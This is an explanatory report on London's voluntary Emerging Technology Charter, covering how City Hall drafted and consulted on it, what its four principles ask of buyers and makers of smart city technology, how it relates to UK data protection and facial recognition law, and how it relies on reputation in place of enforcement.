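# The Emerging Technology Charter for London: drafting, principles and intended use

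## Why London wanted a charter and how it was drafted

The Emerging Technology Charter for London is a set of voluntary guidelines on how public bodies and companies should trial and use new data-gathering technology in London. The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, launched it on 23 September 2021. It covers smart city technology, meaning new data-enabled technology used in public services or in the public realm (places open to the public, such as streets, squares, parks and stations). This includes sensors, cameras, drones, robots and software that makes decisions automatically. The adopted text, the Greater London Authority's *An Emerging Technology Charter for London* (2021), sets out four principles (be open, respect diversity, be trustworthy with people's data, be sustainable) and suggests measures for each. It is mainly for "buyers", the bodies that commission technology, and "makers", the companies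 that design and sell it.

The Greater London Authority (GLA), or City Hall, is the city-wide government and consists of the Mayor and the London Assembly. The GLA and the bodies under the Mayor, such as Transport for London (TfL) and the Mayor's policing office, form the GLA Group. However, 32 borough councils, which are independent of the Mayor, run most local services. City Hall also lacks the power to regulate technology. Theo Blackwell, the official behind the Charter, told Tech Monitor at the launch that American cities have "substantially greater" powers, while local governments in the UK must rely on national rules.

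Blackwell became London's first Chief Digital Officer in September 2017. The job relies mostly on persuasion. According to the Greater London Authority (GLA)'s *Smarter London Together Roadmap 2018–21* (2021), a progress report to the Mayor, the Chief Digital Officer provides strategic digital leadership, brings the boroughs together on the Mayor's behalf and promotes partnerships with companies and communities. Blackwell also chaired the Smart London Board, which advised the Mayor on technology and data. The GLA's *Smart London Board* lists members from firms such as Arup and Accenture, from universities, and from TfL, Camden council and Citizens Advice. A working group of the board advised Blackwell on drafting the charter. In 2021, 19 boroughs, London Councils and the GLA were also working together on technology through the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI).

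A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) identifies a project's privacy risks and how its owners will reduce them. UK law requires one where a use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk, but does not oblige anyone to publish it. From the first draft onwards, the Charter's drafters wanted DPIAs to be published.

### What prompted the Charter

In 2020 the Mayor commissioned Digital Catapult, a British technology innovation agency, to forecast technology trends over the next 15 years. Its report described a base layer of infrastructure made up of 5G and later mobile networks, artificial intelligence (AI), the internet of things (everyday equipment that sends data over the internet) and perhaps quantum computing. Services such as robotics, virtual and augmented reality, and blockchain would form a second layer on top.

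In an interview with SmartCitiesWorld, Blackwell said London was at a tipping point. He expected 5G to take off, allowing wider use of AI and larger sensor networks, and costs to fall. The number of uses could then grow very quickly, and City Hall wanted to set out its expectations before that happened. This forecast went into the Charter almost unchanged. The Charter's introduction contains, nearly word for word, the list of technologies that *London's future as a smart city* (Blackwell, 2022) attributes to Digital Catapult.

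The report also had a commercial side, as it identified fields in which London could lead the world. Khan wanted the city to be a "test-bed for innovation", and the Charter was meant from the start to attract companies and reassure residents.

London already had some experience of reassuring people about new uses of technology and data. The Metropolitan Police had piloted live facial recognition, software that compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted faces, and the London Policing Ethics Panel had reported on its use. TfL had collected anonymised wi-fi data on the Underground and had written guidance for companies that wanted to test driverless vehicles. In March 2020 the health service had held a citizens' summit on joining up health and social care records. Each of these efforts produced recommendations or procedures for a single technology or kind of data. The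 Charter was to supply London's "first general principles", in the words of the progress report.

*London charter to set the ground rules for emerging technology* (Wray, 2020) also names foreign models, including San Francisco's Emerging Technology Board, Boston's Smart Cities Playbook and Helsinki's MyData initiatives, and reports that City Hall would begin with a "discovery exercise" to bring such work together. It is hard to see how much London took from them. Both the first draft and the final Charter use TfL's wi-fi project and its driverless vehicle guidance as worked examples, but neither cites San Francisco, Boston or MyData. The visible foreign influence is the declaration of the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, a network London belongs to, which both texts link to.

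Covid-19 made the matter more pressing, as people argued publicly about contact-tracing apps and street sensors. Slides by Blackwell (2021), in *Smart Cities 2021*, list City Hall's worries. Critics described some systems as a "black box" closed to public scrutiny. AI might infer sensitive facts about people from non-sensitive data. Biased data could harm whole groups, and even a fair project could run into trouble if its owners involved citizens late.

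### From the commission to the first draft

Khan announced the commission on 30 July 2020, in the Greater London Authority's *Mayor to help set course for tech innovations in London* (2020). The Charter would contain the criteria that innovations "should meet before they are deployed in the capital", but a spokesperson for the Mayor told Wray the same day that it would be voluntary and that any suggestions about procurement would be "only" guidance. The announcement listed four areas: ways of working, data, design, and privacy and security. City Hall hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the work took almost nine months longer.

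Blackwell brought a draft to the Smart London Board on 2 November 2020. It had 15 minutes on the agenda of a 90-minute meeting, and members were asked for reviews and comments (Greater London Authority, *Smart London Board meeting*, 2020). The following March, the board had ten minutes for an update (Greater London Authority, *Smart London Board meeting*, 2021). Most of the detailed work must have happened elsewhere, in the working group or among City Hall staff.

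The draft that City Hall published in early December, the Greater London Authority's *An Emerging Technology Charter for London*, also had four principles, but they were not the later four. They were:

1. Work openly, and in ways that innovators, public services and residents share and can trust.
2. Design and use technology lawfully, with regard for equality, diversity and people's human rights.
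3. Handle data within the law, ethically and safely, from its collection to its sharing.
4. Help London to recover from Covid-19 in the long term.

A second part described what City Hall would do for companies that wanted to sell to the public sector. It acknowledged that small firms often struggle to find out who to speak to, whether there is a budget and when they can bid.

### The first consultation

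City Hall consulted residents through Talk London, its online community. A survey ran from 26 November to 11 December 2020 alongside two open discussions. The Greater London Authority (GLA) invited members by email, so respondents had already joined a City Hall forum and then chose to answer. In the GLA's *Charter for Emerging Technology*, its June 2021 account of the results, Blackwell acknowledged that the sample was not representative and probably leaned towards people interested in technology.

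Even the size of the sample is uncertain. Blackwell reported 741 participants, while the Greater London Authority's *An Emerging Tech Charter for London* (2020), an entry on the London Datastore, City Hall's public data website, gives 794 responses. Neither page explains the difference, though a gap of 53 would not change the overall findings.

Of those who answered, 88% supported trials of new technology by London's public services. It mattered a good deal who ran the trial. The net score, meaning the share in favour minus the share against, was +81% for public services such as TfL or the NHS, +42% for large technology companies and +39% for landowners. Views of particular technologies varied even more:

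| Technology | Net favourable |
|---|---|
| Environmental sensors (air quality, wildlife, footfall) | +82% |
| 5G | +65% |
| Augmented and virtual reality | +18% |
| AI and machine learning | +15% |
| "Computers making decisions with algorithms" | −4% |

Because the sample was self-selected, the order of these items is more reliable than their levels. If technology enthusiasts were over-represented, the true figures for all Londoners were probably lower, which makes the negative score for algorithmic decisions the most informative result. However, the 19-point gap between the last two rows may partly reflect wording, since the December draft described AI, too, as computers making decisions. One participant in the open discussion cited that summer's school exam grades, which an algorithm had set, as an example of what could go wrong.

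The survey also found that 89% thought a public register of all data-collecting sensors in London was important or very important. That figure needs careful reading as support for what City Hall did next. The December draft already provided for a register of DPIAs, which is narrower than a register of sensors because a device that gathers no personal data normally needs no DPIA.

The written comments were less favourable than the percentages. The Greater London Authority's *Charter for Emerging Technology* (2020) preserves the general discussion, in which one participant liked the idea of a charter but thought it needed to be binding, or at least to carry some penalty. Several worried about people without the right devices. A Londoner with neither a bank card nor a smartphone hoped Underground ticket machines would keep taking cash. Another objected to Camden council's plan to abolish scratchcard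 parking permits.

A separate discussion of the draft principles, in the Greater London Authority's *Have your say on the draft Charter for Emerging Technology* (2020), stayed open until 26 February 2021 and drew only eight comments. Two of them look prescient now. One asked City Hall to replace the Covid principle with a more general goal such as benefit to all Londoners. The other proposed a fifth principle, on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and a "steady-state economy".

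### Workshops and the three-principle draft

From January to May 2021, City Hall consulted specialists and politicians. techUK, the trade association of British technology companies, held a workshop for its members with the Greater London Authority (GLA) in January, according to its *Emerging Technology Charter for London launched*. Digital Catapult, the Smart Mobility Living Lab (a test site for transport technology in Greenwich) and the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights also hosted workshops. London councillors had their own workshop, and City Hall surveyed them throughout March. Councillors were an obvious group to ask because residents complain to them when a new mast or sensor goes up. The GLA's *Charter for Emerging Technology*, the project's main page, lists all these sessions but does not report what participants said, so it is difficult to judge how far companies or councillors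 shaped particular clauses.

In May 2021 Khan won re-election on a manifesto that promised the Charter. A second draft followed on 16 June, with three principles: working in the open, respecting diversity, and trustworthiness. It no longer had a separate heading for Covid recovery, which City Hall said all three remaining principles addressed.

The second consultation was a discussion on Talk London without a survey. City Hall planned to close it on 16 August but kept it open until the 31st. It received 44 comments, which the Greater London Authority's *Key principles for new technology in London* (2021) reproduces. One participant could not see why the principles omitted a green economy with zero carbon emissions and called them "worthless" without it. Another suggested a principle of purpose, requiring each proposal to show a credible benefit for citizens and nature. Others wanted guaranteed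 alternatives for people who cannot use digital services, and one wanted no facial recognition in public areas.

One reader noticed that the meaning of "we" kept changing. In the first principle it meant people who shared information with City Hall, while in the second it seemed to mean City Hall itself. The September text partly fixed this by replacing "we" in the June draft with "London strongly believes" and "London requires", but the first principle still begins with what "we aspire" to do.

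### What changed between December and September

Computer Weekly's *London publishes guidelines for ethical use of smart city tech* called the September 2021 text the fourth version. The December draft and the final Charter are the most useful versions to compare. City Hall has edited the online measure on DPIAs since the launch, so the table uses the launch wording that Computer Weekly quoted.

| Matter | December 2020 draft | September 2021 Charter | Origin of the change |
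|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth principle | Recovery from Covid-19 | Sustainability | Consultation, according to Blackwell |
| Data from technology that a public body commissions | "Full and free access" for that body | No clause | Unexplained |
| Non-personal data from public spaces | Makers and buyers should share it "by default" | They "can" share it | Unexplained |
| DPIAs | Organisations should send them to City Hall for publication | City Hall recommends publication | Unexplained |
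| Updates on trials | For local authorities and the community | For the commissioning body | Unexplained |
| Functions not in use | Disclose them and set a threshold for using them | Disclose them and the process for using them | Unexplained |
| People without devices or digital skills | No clause | Continued access when technology replaces a service | Matches public comments |
| Biometric data | No clause | High bar for bodies outside law enforcement | Data protection regulator's opinion of June 2021 |
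| Look of hardware in the street | No clause | Consider the effect on the neighbourhood | Councillors, according to Blackwell |
| Help for suppliers | Eleven pledges by City Hall | None | Unexplained |

The sustainability principle has the best-documented history. Blackwell told Computer Weekly that it "became very clear that people wanted a separate principle", and that the team had started with the ethics of technology and had come to see how physical supposedly virtual systems are. Comments from both consultations support this, although Blackwell did not say how many people had asked for the principle. It was added late. The GLA's progress report, dated October 2021, still describes a Charter that has three principles and has yet to launch, so that passage evidently predates the fourth. The idea was partly present in the old Covid principle, which mentioned data sharing for climate goals,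 and a related measure now appears under sustainability.

In the SmartCitiesWorld interview, Blackwell credited local councillors with raising the question of whether the look of a 5G transmitter or a sensor suits a street or spoils it. The clause on biometric data came from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and stops well short of the ban that one participant had wanted.

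The clause on people without devices is harder to trace. It is absent from the December draft but appears in an undated summary, the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights' *An Emerging Tech Charter for London*. Residents had pressed the point in the first discussion, so they are the most likely source, but City Hall never said so. City Hall also removed the Covid principle after a commenter asked for it to be reworded, but did not say whether the two were connected.

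The final Charter dropped the first draft's clause on "full and free access", which *London unveils first draft of Emerging Technology Charter* (Wray, 2020) highlighted near the top. The clause mattered because a council can pay for a network of sensors and then find that the supplier controls the readings. To prevent this, the draft pointed buyers to wording from LOTI that they could paste into a tender. A voluntary charter could not have forced anyone to use it, but the clause would have given every borough the same opening demand. Such terms have proved useful in London. TfL made data sharing a contract condition of its e-scooter trials, and Blackwell told Tech Monitor that TfL therefore knew where the scooters were and could have the operators clear them away. The final version keeps only the softer sentence on non-personal data, and ties it to readings on things like energy, air quality,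 noise and congestion.

Two smaller cuts had a similar effect. Under the December draft, those running a trial would report to the community before and after it and explain why they had or had not gone on to the next stage. In the final text, they report to the body that commissioned the trial. The Charter still calls for communication with local people who might be affected, but it no longer says they should hear the results. The draft also described informed consent as a "deep ethical" obligation, but by June 2021 the sentence referred only to legal requirements in general.

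The pledges to suppliers had included open competitions to solve city problems, clearer routes into local government contracts and earlier talks with the market before a tender. They were followed by seven aims, including that nobody should be having sales conversations "which don't go anywhere". All of this was cut, leaving a Charter about what others should do, even though some companies were asking what London would do in return for their cooperation. City Hall did not abandon the work itself, as the October 2021 progress report lists several of the same programmes as under way.

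### The Emerging Technology Board

Under the July 2020 announcement, the sub-group that was to write the Charter would also explore launching a London Emerging Technology Board, a panel of experts from the city's technology sector who would inform City Hall's work on technology and data. San Francisco's board had the same name. Neither the December draft nor the final Charter mentions the London board, and there is no sign that City Hall ever set it up.

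In November 2022 City Hall said that the Smart London Board had achieved all its goals and replaced it with the Data for London Advisory Board. Bdaily's *Mayor cements London as new centre for "data economy and innovation"* (2022) reported the first meeting. The new members came from business, the public sector and civil society, much like those described in the 2020 announcement, but they were mainly to work on a data strategy for London and a new data-sharing platform.

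## What the four principles ask for

The published Charter lists 17 measures under its four principles. The Greater London Authority calls the measures suggestions and says every principle should apply to every technology, though some measures may not. A buyer therefore has to work out which measures fit its project. It must also identify which ones the law already requires, because the Authority does not mark them.

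Take a borough that wants cameras to count pedestrians on a high street. Most of the measures would apply to it in some form.

### Be open

The borough would start by explaining in plain English what the cameras are, what they can do, why it is using them and, where appropriate, the legal and ethical basis for doing so. Organisations that handle personal information must already issue a privacy notice, which, according to the Greater London Authority's *London Privacy Register*, tells people why they collect the information, where they store it and for how long. The Charter covers all smart city technology, so an air quality sensor that collects no personal information should come with an explanation too.

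The borough should also contact local people whom the cameras might affect, and give them an easy way to "talk back to you and make changes". An email address on a lamp post would be enough to let people comment. Letting them make changes is harder, because City Hall did not specify who decides on changes or whether the borough has to reply.

At the launch, Blackwell complained that Londoners could not easily find out how a new technology's privacy risks had been identified and managed, according to the Greater London Authority's *Mayor lays out pathway for ethical use of tech*. City Hall therefore recommends publishing DPIAs, although the law does not require it. A project's owner fills in a form and asks City Hall to add the completed document to the London Privacy Register, its public list of DPIAs. Computer Weekly's *Mayor launches London Privacy Register for smart city information* reports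 that the ICO also recommends publishing them.

If the cameras are only on trial, whoever runs the trial should regularly update the commissioning body, before and after the trial, on what went well and what did not. City Hall modelled this on TfL's guidance for trials of driverless vehicles.

The last measure covers unused functions in a product. A camera bought to count people may come with software that can also estimate their age or recognise their faces. Even if the borough leaves these functions off, it should disclose them and explain when and how it might use them. City Hall mentions software-as-a-service in particular. The supplier runs and updates this kind of software remotely, so a camera could gain functions after the borough has bought it. This may be the most useful of the five measures, because data protection law deals mainly with what an organisation does with data and much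 less with what its equipment could do later.

### Respect diversity

Makers should design around users' needs, test with users at every stage and keep revising the product in response. They should hire a more diverse workforce, for example by joining City Hall's Technology Design Lab. They should consider how a product might affect people, communities and the planet. City Hall links to a method for doing this called consequence scanning, from the think tank Doteveryone, in which a team lists a product's intended and unintended consequences and decides which to reduce.

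Public bodies have a firmer obligation under the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires them to have "due regard" to three aims: ending unlawful discrimination, advancing equality of opportunity, and fostering good relations between people who share a protected characteristic, such as age, disability, race or sex, and people who do not. This means they must properly consider these aims when making decisions, but they do not have to reach a particular result. The duty applies to the borough, and to the camera company only if the company is carrying out a public function.

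Under the Charter, public bodies should set out how a technology meets this duty, for example by explicitly considering any bias, "notably but not exclusively racial bias", in the data, the system or the decision. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the duty because it had never tried to establish whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A borough that relied only on a supplier's assurance that a product was fair would also risk breaching the duty.

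Under the Charter, public bodies should also have a clear reason if a technology leaves certain groups out. If a technology replaces an existing service, people who lack the device or skills to use it should still be able to get the service. City Hall presents this as an example of meeting the equality duty, but it goes further than the duty. Having no smartphone is not a protected characteristic, although many people without one are old or disabled, and the duty does not guarantee an outcome. A council that moved parking permits to an app could comply with the Equality Act by considering the effects carefully and going ahead, but to follow the Charter it would have to keep another way of getting a permit.

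Finally, public buyers can already consider human rights in procurement and may exclude bidders that have broken certain environmental, social and labour laws, but City Hall does not ask them to use these powers.

### Be trustworthy with people's data

City Hall wants organisations to follow the spirit as well as the letter of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the country's main data protection law. However, the law already requires much of the detail. Organisations must have a justification for collecting personal data, and they must practise privacy by design, which means building privacy protection into a product from the start and maintaining it throughout the product's life.

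The Charter warns that a system that can tell one person from another is using personal data even if it never collects names. Data protection law therefore applies to a camera that gives each passer-by a code and follows the code across a square, but probably not to a beam that only counts people crossing a line.

Users should also be able to opt out easily, even at a later stage, and know how long an organisation will hold their data. The law already requires organisations to tell people about the holding period, but the legal right to object is narrower than the Charter's opt-out, because it applies only in some circumstances and an organisation with compelling grounds can often refuse. The Charter's opt-out works better for an app than on a street, where a pedestrian who does not want the borough's cameras to count them can do little except take another route.

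Two measures concern how organisations manage and use data. Data should be of high quality and come with metadata that describes where it came from and how it was collected. Organisations should also consider the decisions people make using the data. If the borough uses its pedestrian counts to decide which streets to clean less often, it should examine that decision as well as the cameras. City Hall suggests data ethics tools for this, such as the Open Data Institute's Data Ethics Canvas.

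On cyber security, buyers and makers should follow the National Cyber Security Centre's guidance on connected places and the relevant steps in the government's Technology Code of Practice. They also need a plan to keep the technology and its data secure for its whole lifetime. For a buyer, that means asking before signing how long the supplier will issue security updates, because street hardware can easily remain in use after the supplier stops supporting it.

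### The clause on facial recognition

In June 2021, three months before the charter's launch, the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, published a legal opinion, *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places*. It covers cameras that automatically collect biometric data (body measurements that can identify a person) from everyone within range. Its definition of public places includes privately owned premises such as shops and leisure venues.

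The ICO had examined 14 uses or proposals, 11 of them for some form of surveillance. It had completed six investigations, and the organisations in all six had stopped using the technology. Denham wrote in a blog post quoted by Computer Weekly that none of the organisations under investigation could fully justify their use of it. The systems that went live had probably processed the faces of many people, potentially millions.

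To use live facial recognition lawfully, according to the ICO, an organisation has to do the following:

1. Identify a specific and legitimate purpose.
2. Find a lawful basis for using personal data and, in most cases, a separate legal condition for using sensitive data. Consent will rarely work, because walking into a shop does not count as consent.
3. Show that the system is necessary. It must be an effective and targeted way to achieve the purpose, and no less intrusive method could reasonably do the same. Saving money is not a sufficient reason.
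4. Show that the purpose is important enough to justify the intrusion.
5. Check that the system is accurate enough, deal with the risk of bias and tell people clearly what is happening.
6. Complete a DPIA before starting, and consult the ICO if a high risk remains.

Denham concluded that there was "a high bar" for lawful use. The Charter changed this to "a very high bar" and named three of the tests: bias, the effect on people's rights and freedoms, and whether less intrusive measures would be enough. The Greater London Authority added that technologies which cannot meet the ICO's tests "should not be deployed in London".

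This sentence adds little to the law, although it is the firmest in the Charter and reads like a ban, because a system that failed the tests would very likely be unlawful anyway. Denham also wrote that it was not her role to endorse or ban particular technologies, and that she would judge each case on its facts. Whether a system passes depends on who is using it, where and for what, so the same camera might pass at one site and fail at another. City Hall's sentence makes passing sound like a property of the technology itself.

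The clause covers "non-law-enforcement bodies", such as a retailer, landowner, museum or borough using facial recognition on its own customers or visitors. It does not cover police use, despite the Metropolitan Police's earlier pilots. The ICO's opinion also leaves out law enforcement, because a different part of the Data Protection Act 2018 governs data processing for that purpose. The government has since looked at police use separately, and the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) mentions a Home Office consultation on a new legal framework for biometrics and facial recognition.

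Even a private estate's cameras could fall outside the Charter's clause if the police control the system for their own purposes and the landowner only operates it for them, because the ICO says the law enforcement rules then apply to both the police and the landowner.

The clause is also broader than the opinion City Hall links to. It applies to biometric data "such as" live facial recognition, and Computer Weekly gave eyeball tracking as another example. The opinion covers only live facial recognition, so a buyer of eye-tracking billboards would still have to obey data protection law but would find no tests there written for that technology.

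### Be sustainable

Under the sustainability principle, buyers and makers should account for a technology's impact over its whole life, from design and use to retirement. This may involve cutting carbon from production, considering the energy used to process data, and having an end-of-life plan for hardware. The stated reason is the Mayor's goal of a net zero carbon city by 2030, but the principle sets no emissions limit for individual projects.

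City Hall also encourages using smart technology to gather data on buildings and the natural environment, such as water consumption and noise. Owners can share non-personal data of this kind from public places with the London Datastore so that others can compare conditions across the city. In the example, the borough could share hourly pedestrian totals but not its footage.

Under the third measure, the borough should consider how its cameras will affect the look and feel of the neighbourhood before it puts them up. It should also plan how to remove and dispose of them responsibly. A buyer could write both into its contract, with a removal date and a named party to pay for the work, though City Hall does not suggest any contract wording.

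### How much of it is already law

The measures differ a good deal in legal force. Some combine a legal duty with an addition to it, so the table lists the two parts separately.

| Legal force | What the Charter contains |
|---|---|
| Restates a legal duty | DPIAs for high-risk projects; the equality duty, including attention to bias (public bodies); privacy by design; justified collection of personal data; telling people how long data will be held; the ICO's tests for live facial recognition |
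| Goes beyond the law | Publication of DPIAs; explanations of technology that uses no personal data; disclosure of unused functions; a general opt-out; continued service for people without the device or skills |
| Recommends good practice | Dialogue with residents; updates on trials; user-centred design; diverse hiring; consequence scanning; ethics tools; metadata; use of official cyber security guidance; life-cycle planning; sharing of environmental data; care over the look and removal of hardware |

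Some of these placements are debatable. For example, data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data secure, but it does not make the National Cyber Security Centre's advice on connected places compulsory. Planning rules may also control some street hardware.

City Hall's wording is firmest on facial recognition, where the law was already strict. The measures that would change most for Londoners, such as publishing a DPIA or keeping an offline service, are up to each organisation. Because the Charter mixes legal requirements with voluntary measures, a small supplier that reads "The Charter is voluntary" at the top could wrongly take privacy by design to be optional.

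### AI and algorithmic decisions

The Charter's introduction names AI and "automated and algorithmic decision-making", but none of the 17 measures mentions either. Several still apply to them, especially the checks for bias, the plain-English explanation and the attention to decisions that people base on data. The Charter's other material on AI is in a list of resources at the end, which includes the ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, a guide to explaining AI decisions from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the government's Data Ethics Framework and free online courses from the University of Helsinki.

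Suppose a council wants to buy software that ranks applicants for housing. Under the Charter, the council should consider bias and explain what the software does. But the Charter sets no maximum error rate and no test the software must pass before it is used. It also doesn't provide for staff to review the ranking or for applicants to appeal. This gap is surprising, given how wary respondents to City Hall's own survey were of algorithmic decisions.

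Other measures are just as loose. The Charter asks for "regular" updates on a trial and gives a DPIA's owner no deadline for publishing it. No named body judges whether a project complies, which leaves reputation as the main sanction. The Greater London Authority defends the approach as "agile" because it leaves room for technology, legislation and guidance to change. That is partly fair, since a threshold that suits a drone would make no sense for a noise sensor, but City Hall could have set a few thresholds for particular uses. Without any, a supplier can say that it follows the Charter after very little effort, and a councillor would struggle to prove otherwise.

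### Changes in the law since 2021

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR without replacing it. Most of its data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026), and the rest were in force by 19 June.

The largest change for the Charter's purposes is to the rules on decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on somebody. The old law generally prohibited these decisions, with narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the new rules as more permissive and built around safeguards. An organisation can now rely on a much wider range of legal grounds, provided that people can find out about a decision, contest it and have a human review it. Stricter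 rules remain for sensitive data such as health or biometric data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO as saying that the law has moved from a prohibition "to a right of challenge with safeguards".

City Hall had left automated decisions to the law, so the change in the law matters more than it would if the Charter had its own measure. In 2021, the law generally prohibited councils from fully automating decisions. It now permits this under certain conditions, and the Charter adds no request for human review. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) expected later in 2026.

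The Act also eases one of the steps in the facial recognition opinion, but seems to leave the rest much the same. Eight of the ICO's 14 cases relied on "legitimate interests", a lawful basis that requires an organisation to weigh its own interests against those of the people it films. The ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025) explains that organisations can now skip that weighing for certain approved purposes, and the law firm Wiggin lists preventing and detecting crime among them. A shop that wants to spot known thieves might benefit. But it would still have to show that its use of the data was a targeted and proportionate way of preventing crime, and the ICO's *How do we process biometric data lawfully?* still calls for a separate condition for sensitive biometric data.

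The ICO's *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*, which takes note of the 2025 Act, still refers readers to the opinion for guidance on necessity and proportionality. It also tells organisations to complete, update or review their DPIA before every deployment. The ICO's *Biometric data guidance*, which covers biometric recognition more widely, carries a notice that it is under review because of the Act.

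The ICO says that since June 2026 organisations have had to make it easier for people to complain about the use of their personal information, to acknowledge complaints within 30 days and to respond without undue delay. This gives legal backing to part of the Charter's measure on letting residents give feedback, but only where personal data is involved.

City Hall has not revised the Charter in response to any of this. The one clear edit since the launch is to the DPIA measure. In 2021, as quoted by Computer Weekly, City Hall recommended that organisations publish the document on its "central register of DPIAs". It now names the London Privacy Register and asks them to submit a form. A September 2025 copy of the Greater London Authority's *Emerging Technology Charter for London* and the July 2026 version contain the same measures, including the misspelling "princinples". None of the measures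 contradicts the new law, mainly because they refer to the UK GDPR in general terms. But City Hall had said it would add measures as it saw good practice, and the 2026 version has none on automated decisions.

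## Voluntary status, intended users and first reactions

Most of what the Charter adds to existing law is optional, so its effect depends on who chooses to follow it and why.

### Who the Charter addresses

The Greater London Authority's plainest request is that London's local government and public services use the principles when they buy and use smart city technology, and that they be clear and consistent about what they expect from suppliers. It says other buyers, such as landowners and employers, "can" use the principles where relevant. It encourages makers to consider them when designing technology to sell to the public sector, particularly for the public realm, and suggests this will give makers a good basis for talking to buyers before and during procurement.

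The Charter sets no tasks for Londoners and their elected representatives. City Hall tells them that it "will ensure" that data and technology provide value, and that it wants them to have a voice in how technology is designed and deployed in their city. That is a large promise for a voluntary document. In the December 2020 draft, this passage addressed only Londoners. City Hall later added their elected representatives, who became central to Blackwell's account of how the Charter would work.

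This division of users leaves a gap around private sites. The request to makers barely covers a company that sells cameras to shopping centres, because the company is not selling to the public sector. The Charter states only that its customer, a landowner, "can" use the principles. Yet the Charter's firmest sentence, on facial recognition, applies to this kind of site.

City Hall also accepts that public bodies may have their own procedures or ethics frameworks. Brent council, for example, has a Data Ethics Board of outside experts and residents, which advises on projects but takes no formal decisions, according to LOTI's guide to smart city projects. City Hall does not explain what a council should do if its own framework conflicts with the Charter.

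### Adoption without signatories

"We need everyone on board to make this work," Khan said at the launch, as Tech Monitor reported. The Mayor of London's launch announcement, *Mayor lays out pathway for ethical use of future technologies* (2021), encouraged public services, companies, elected representatives and interested Londoners to adopt the Charter.

Neither the announcement nor the Charter explains what adopting the Charter involves, and neither contains a signing procedure or a list of signatories. There is no sign that City Hall ever had either. The Charter's only form is for submitting a DPIA, which concerns a single project. A company can therefore say it has adopted the Charter without telling City Hall, and nobody can count the adopters or remove one that misbehaves.

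The business group London First, now called BusinessLDN, took a different approach in the same week. On 21 September 2021 it launched the London Data Charter, a set of seven principles for sharing data between companies and public bodies. Wray (2021), in *London outlines ethical ground rules for smart city tech*, listed 12 companies that had already committed to it, including BT, Microsoft, Thames Water and Uber. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2021), which drafted the text, published a slightly different list of ten that included Bloomberg. Two weeks later, King's College London announced that it had also signed, in *King's joins London-wide data initiative* (2021).

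Under the terms in BusinessLDN's *Sign up to be a participating organisation in the London Data Charter*, each organisation names a senior person responsible for its commitments, adds its logo to the public charter and commits for 12 months. According to BusinessLDN's *Sign up to the London Data Charter*, only signatories can join its data working group. Blackwell said London's government would also consult signatories and work with them on new data projects. When the charter launched, Uber and UK Power Networks were already studying where electric vehicle charging points would be most useful to drivers.

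The business group's London Data Charter is also voluntary, and its signing terms mention no penalty for breaking it, but critics can at least hold named signatories to their promise. The GLA and TfL have since signed it, though City Hall has never asked companies to sign its own Emerging Technology Charter.

BusinessLDN's *The London Data Charter* describes the two charters as designed to work together. LOTI gives boroughs a practical way to combine them: anyone planning a smart city project should read the Emerging Technology Charter, then encourage suppliers to sign the London Data Charter and hold them to it. This makes suppliers only partly accountable, because the London Data Charter is mainly about sharing data. A supplier could follow all seven of its principles without disclosing the unused functions in its cameras.

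### Why City Hall made it voluntary

Blackwell's main explanation was that City Hall lacked the power to regulate technology. National law can also limit a city's influence over what companies install. Blackwell told Tech Monitor that national law lets telecoms operators deploy their equipment easily, and he wanted at least a discussion about how they do so.

That explains why City Hall could not bind the whole city, but not why it left out its own purchases. The GLA, TfL and the boroughs all buy technology, and they can put conditions in their contracts without any power to regulate. Blackwell said that "at the moment" the Charter was "not tied to any official procurement guidance", but did not explain why.

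TfL's contracts with e-scooter trial operators required them to share data. The trials began in June 2021, after scooters in Paris had been involved in hundreds of collisions and other incidents, and had expanded to nine boroughs by the time the Charter was launched. Companies could legally rent out e-scooters on public roads only as part of such a trial, so any operator that wanted to work in London had to accept TfL's terms. An operator that withheld its data would have broken its contract, regardless of public opinion.

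City Hall has much less leverage over most private uses of technology. A shop can put cameras on its own premises without signing an agreement with a public body, so City Hall may only be able to ask it to follow the Charter. The case for keeping the Charter voluntary is weaker for public purchases. City Hall could have required the GLA Group to apply the Charter and invited the boroughs to copy its contract terms.

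Blackwell also argued that innovators lacked guidance. Advice on innovating responsibly was scattered across government departments, cities, universities and civil society, a problem the national government had acknowledged in a consultation on data law that month. A single reference document can help without binding anyone, because a small company that wants to behave well may mainly need to know what a city expects of it. The Charter is much less useful when a company knows what the city expects but does not want to comply.

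### Reputation as enforcement

In the SmartCitiesWorld interview, Blackwell called enforcement "the sticking point" and said that City Hall was relying on reputation and the ability to win people's trust. The process is supposed to work like this:

1. City Hall puts the questions worth asking about a new technology in one place.
2. A councillor or resident hears of a project and asks them. Why is there no explanation in plain English? Why has nobody published the DPIA?
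3. The buyer or supplier has to answer, and a weak answer damages its reputation.
4. Companies, which already consider reputational risk in their due diligence, expect the questions and prepare for them before they approach a buyer.

Councillors could always ask such questions, as Blackwell acknowledged, but they might not have known what to ask. Most of the benefit would come from the last step, since a few awkward council meetings could lead many companies to prepare differently. That step is also the hardest to check, because a company that quietly improves a product after reading the Charter leaves no public record of it.

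Two of Blackwell's examples suggest that reputation is a weak incentive. The owners of the NHS app and police users of facial recognition did not publish their DPIAs in advance, and Blackwell complained to Tech Monitor that authorities were "constantly playing catch up". These were prominent projects run by bodies with a good deal of public trust to lose. A clear expectation set out beforehand might have made a difference, which is the argument for having a Charter, but a little-known maker of street sensors has less to fear from bad publicity than the NHS does.

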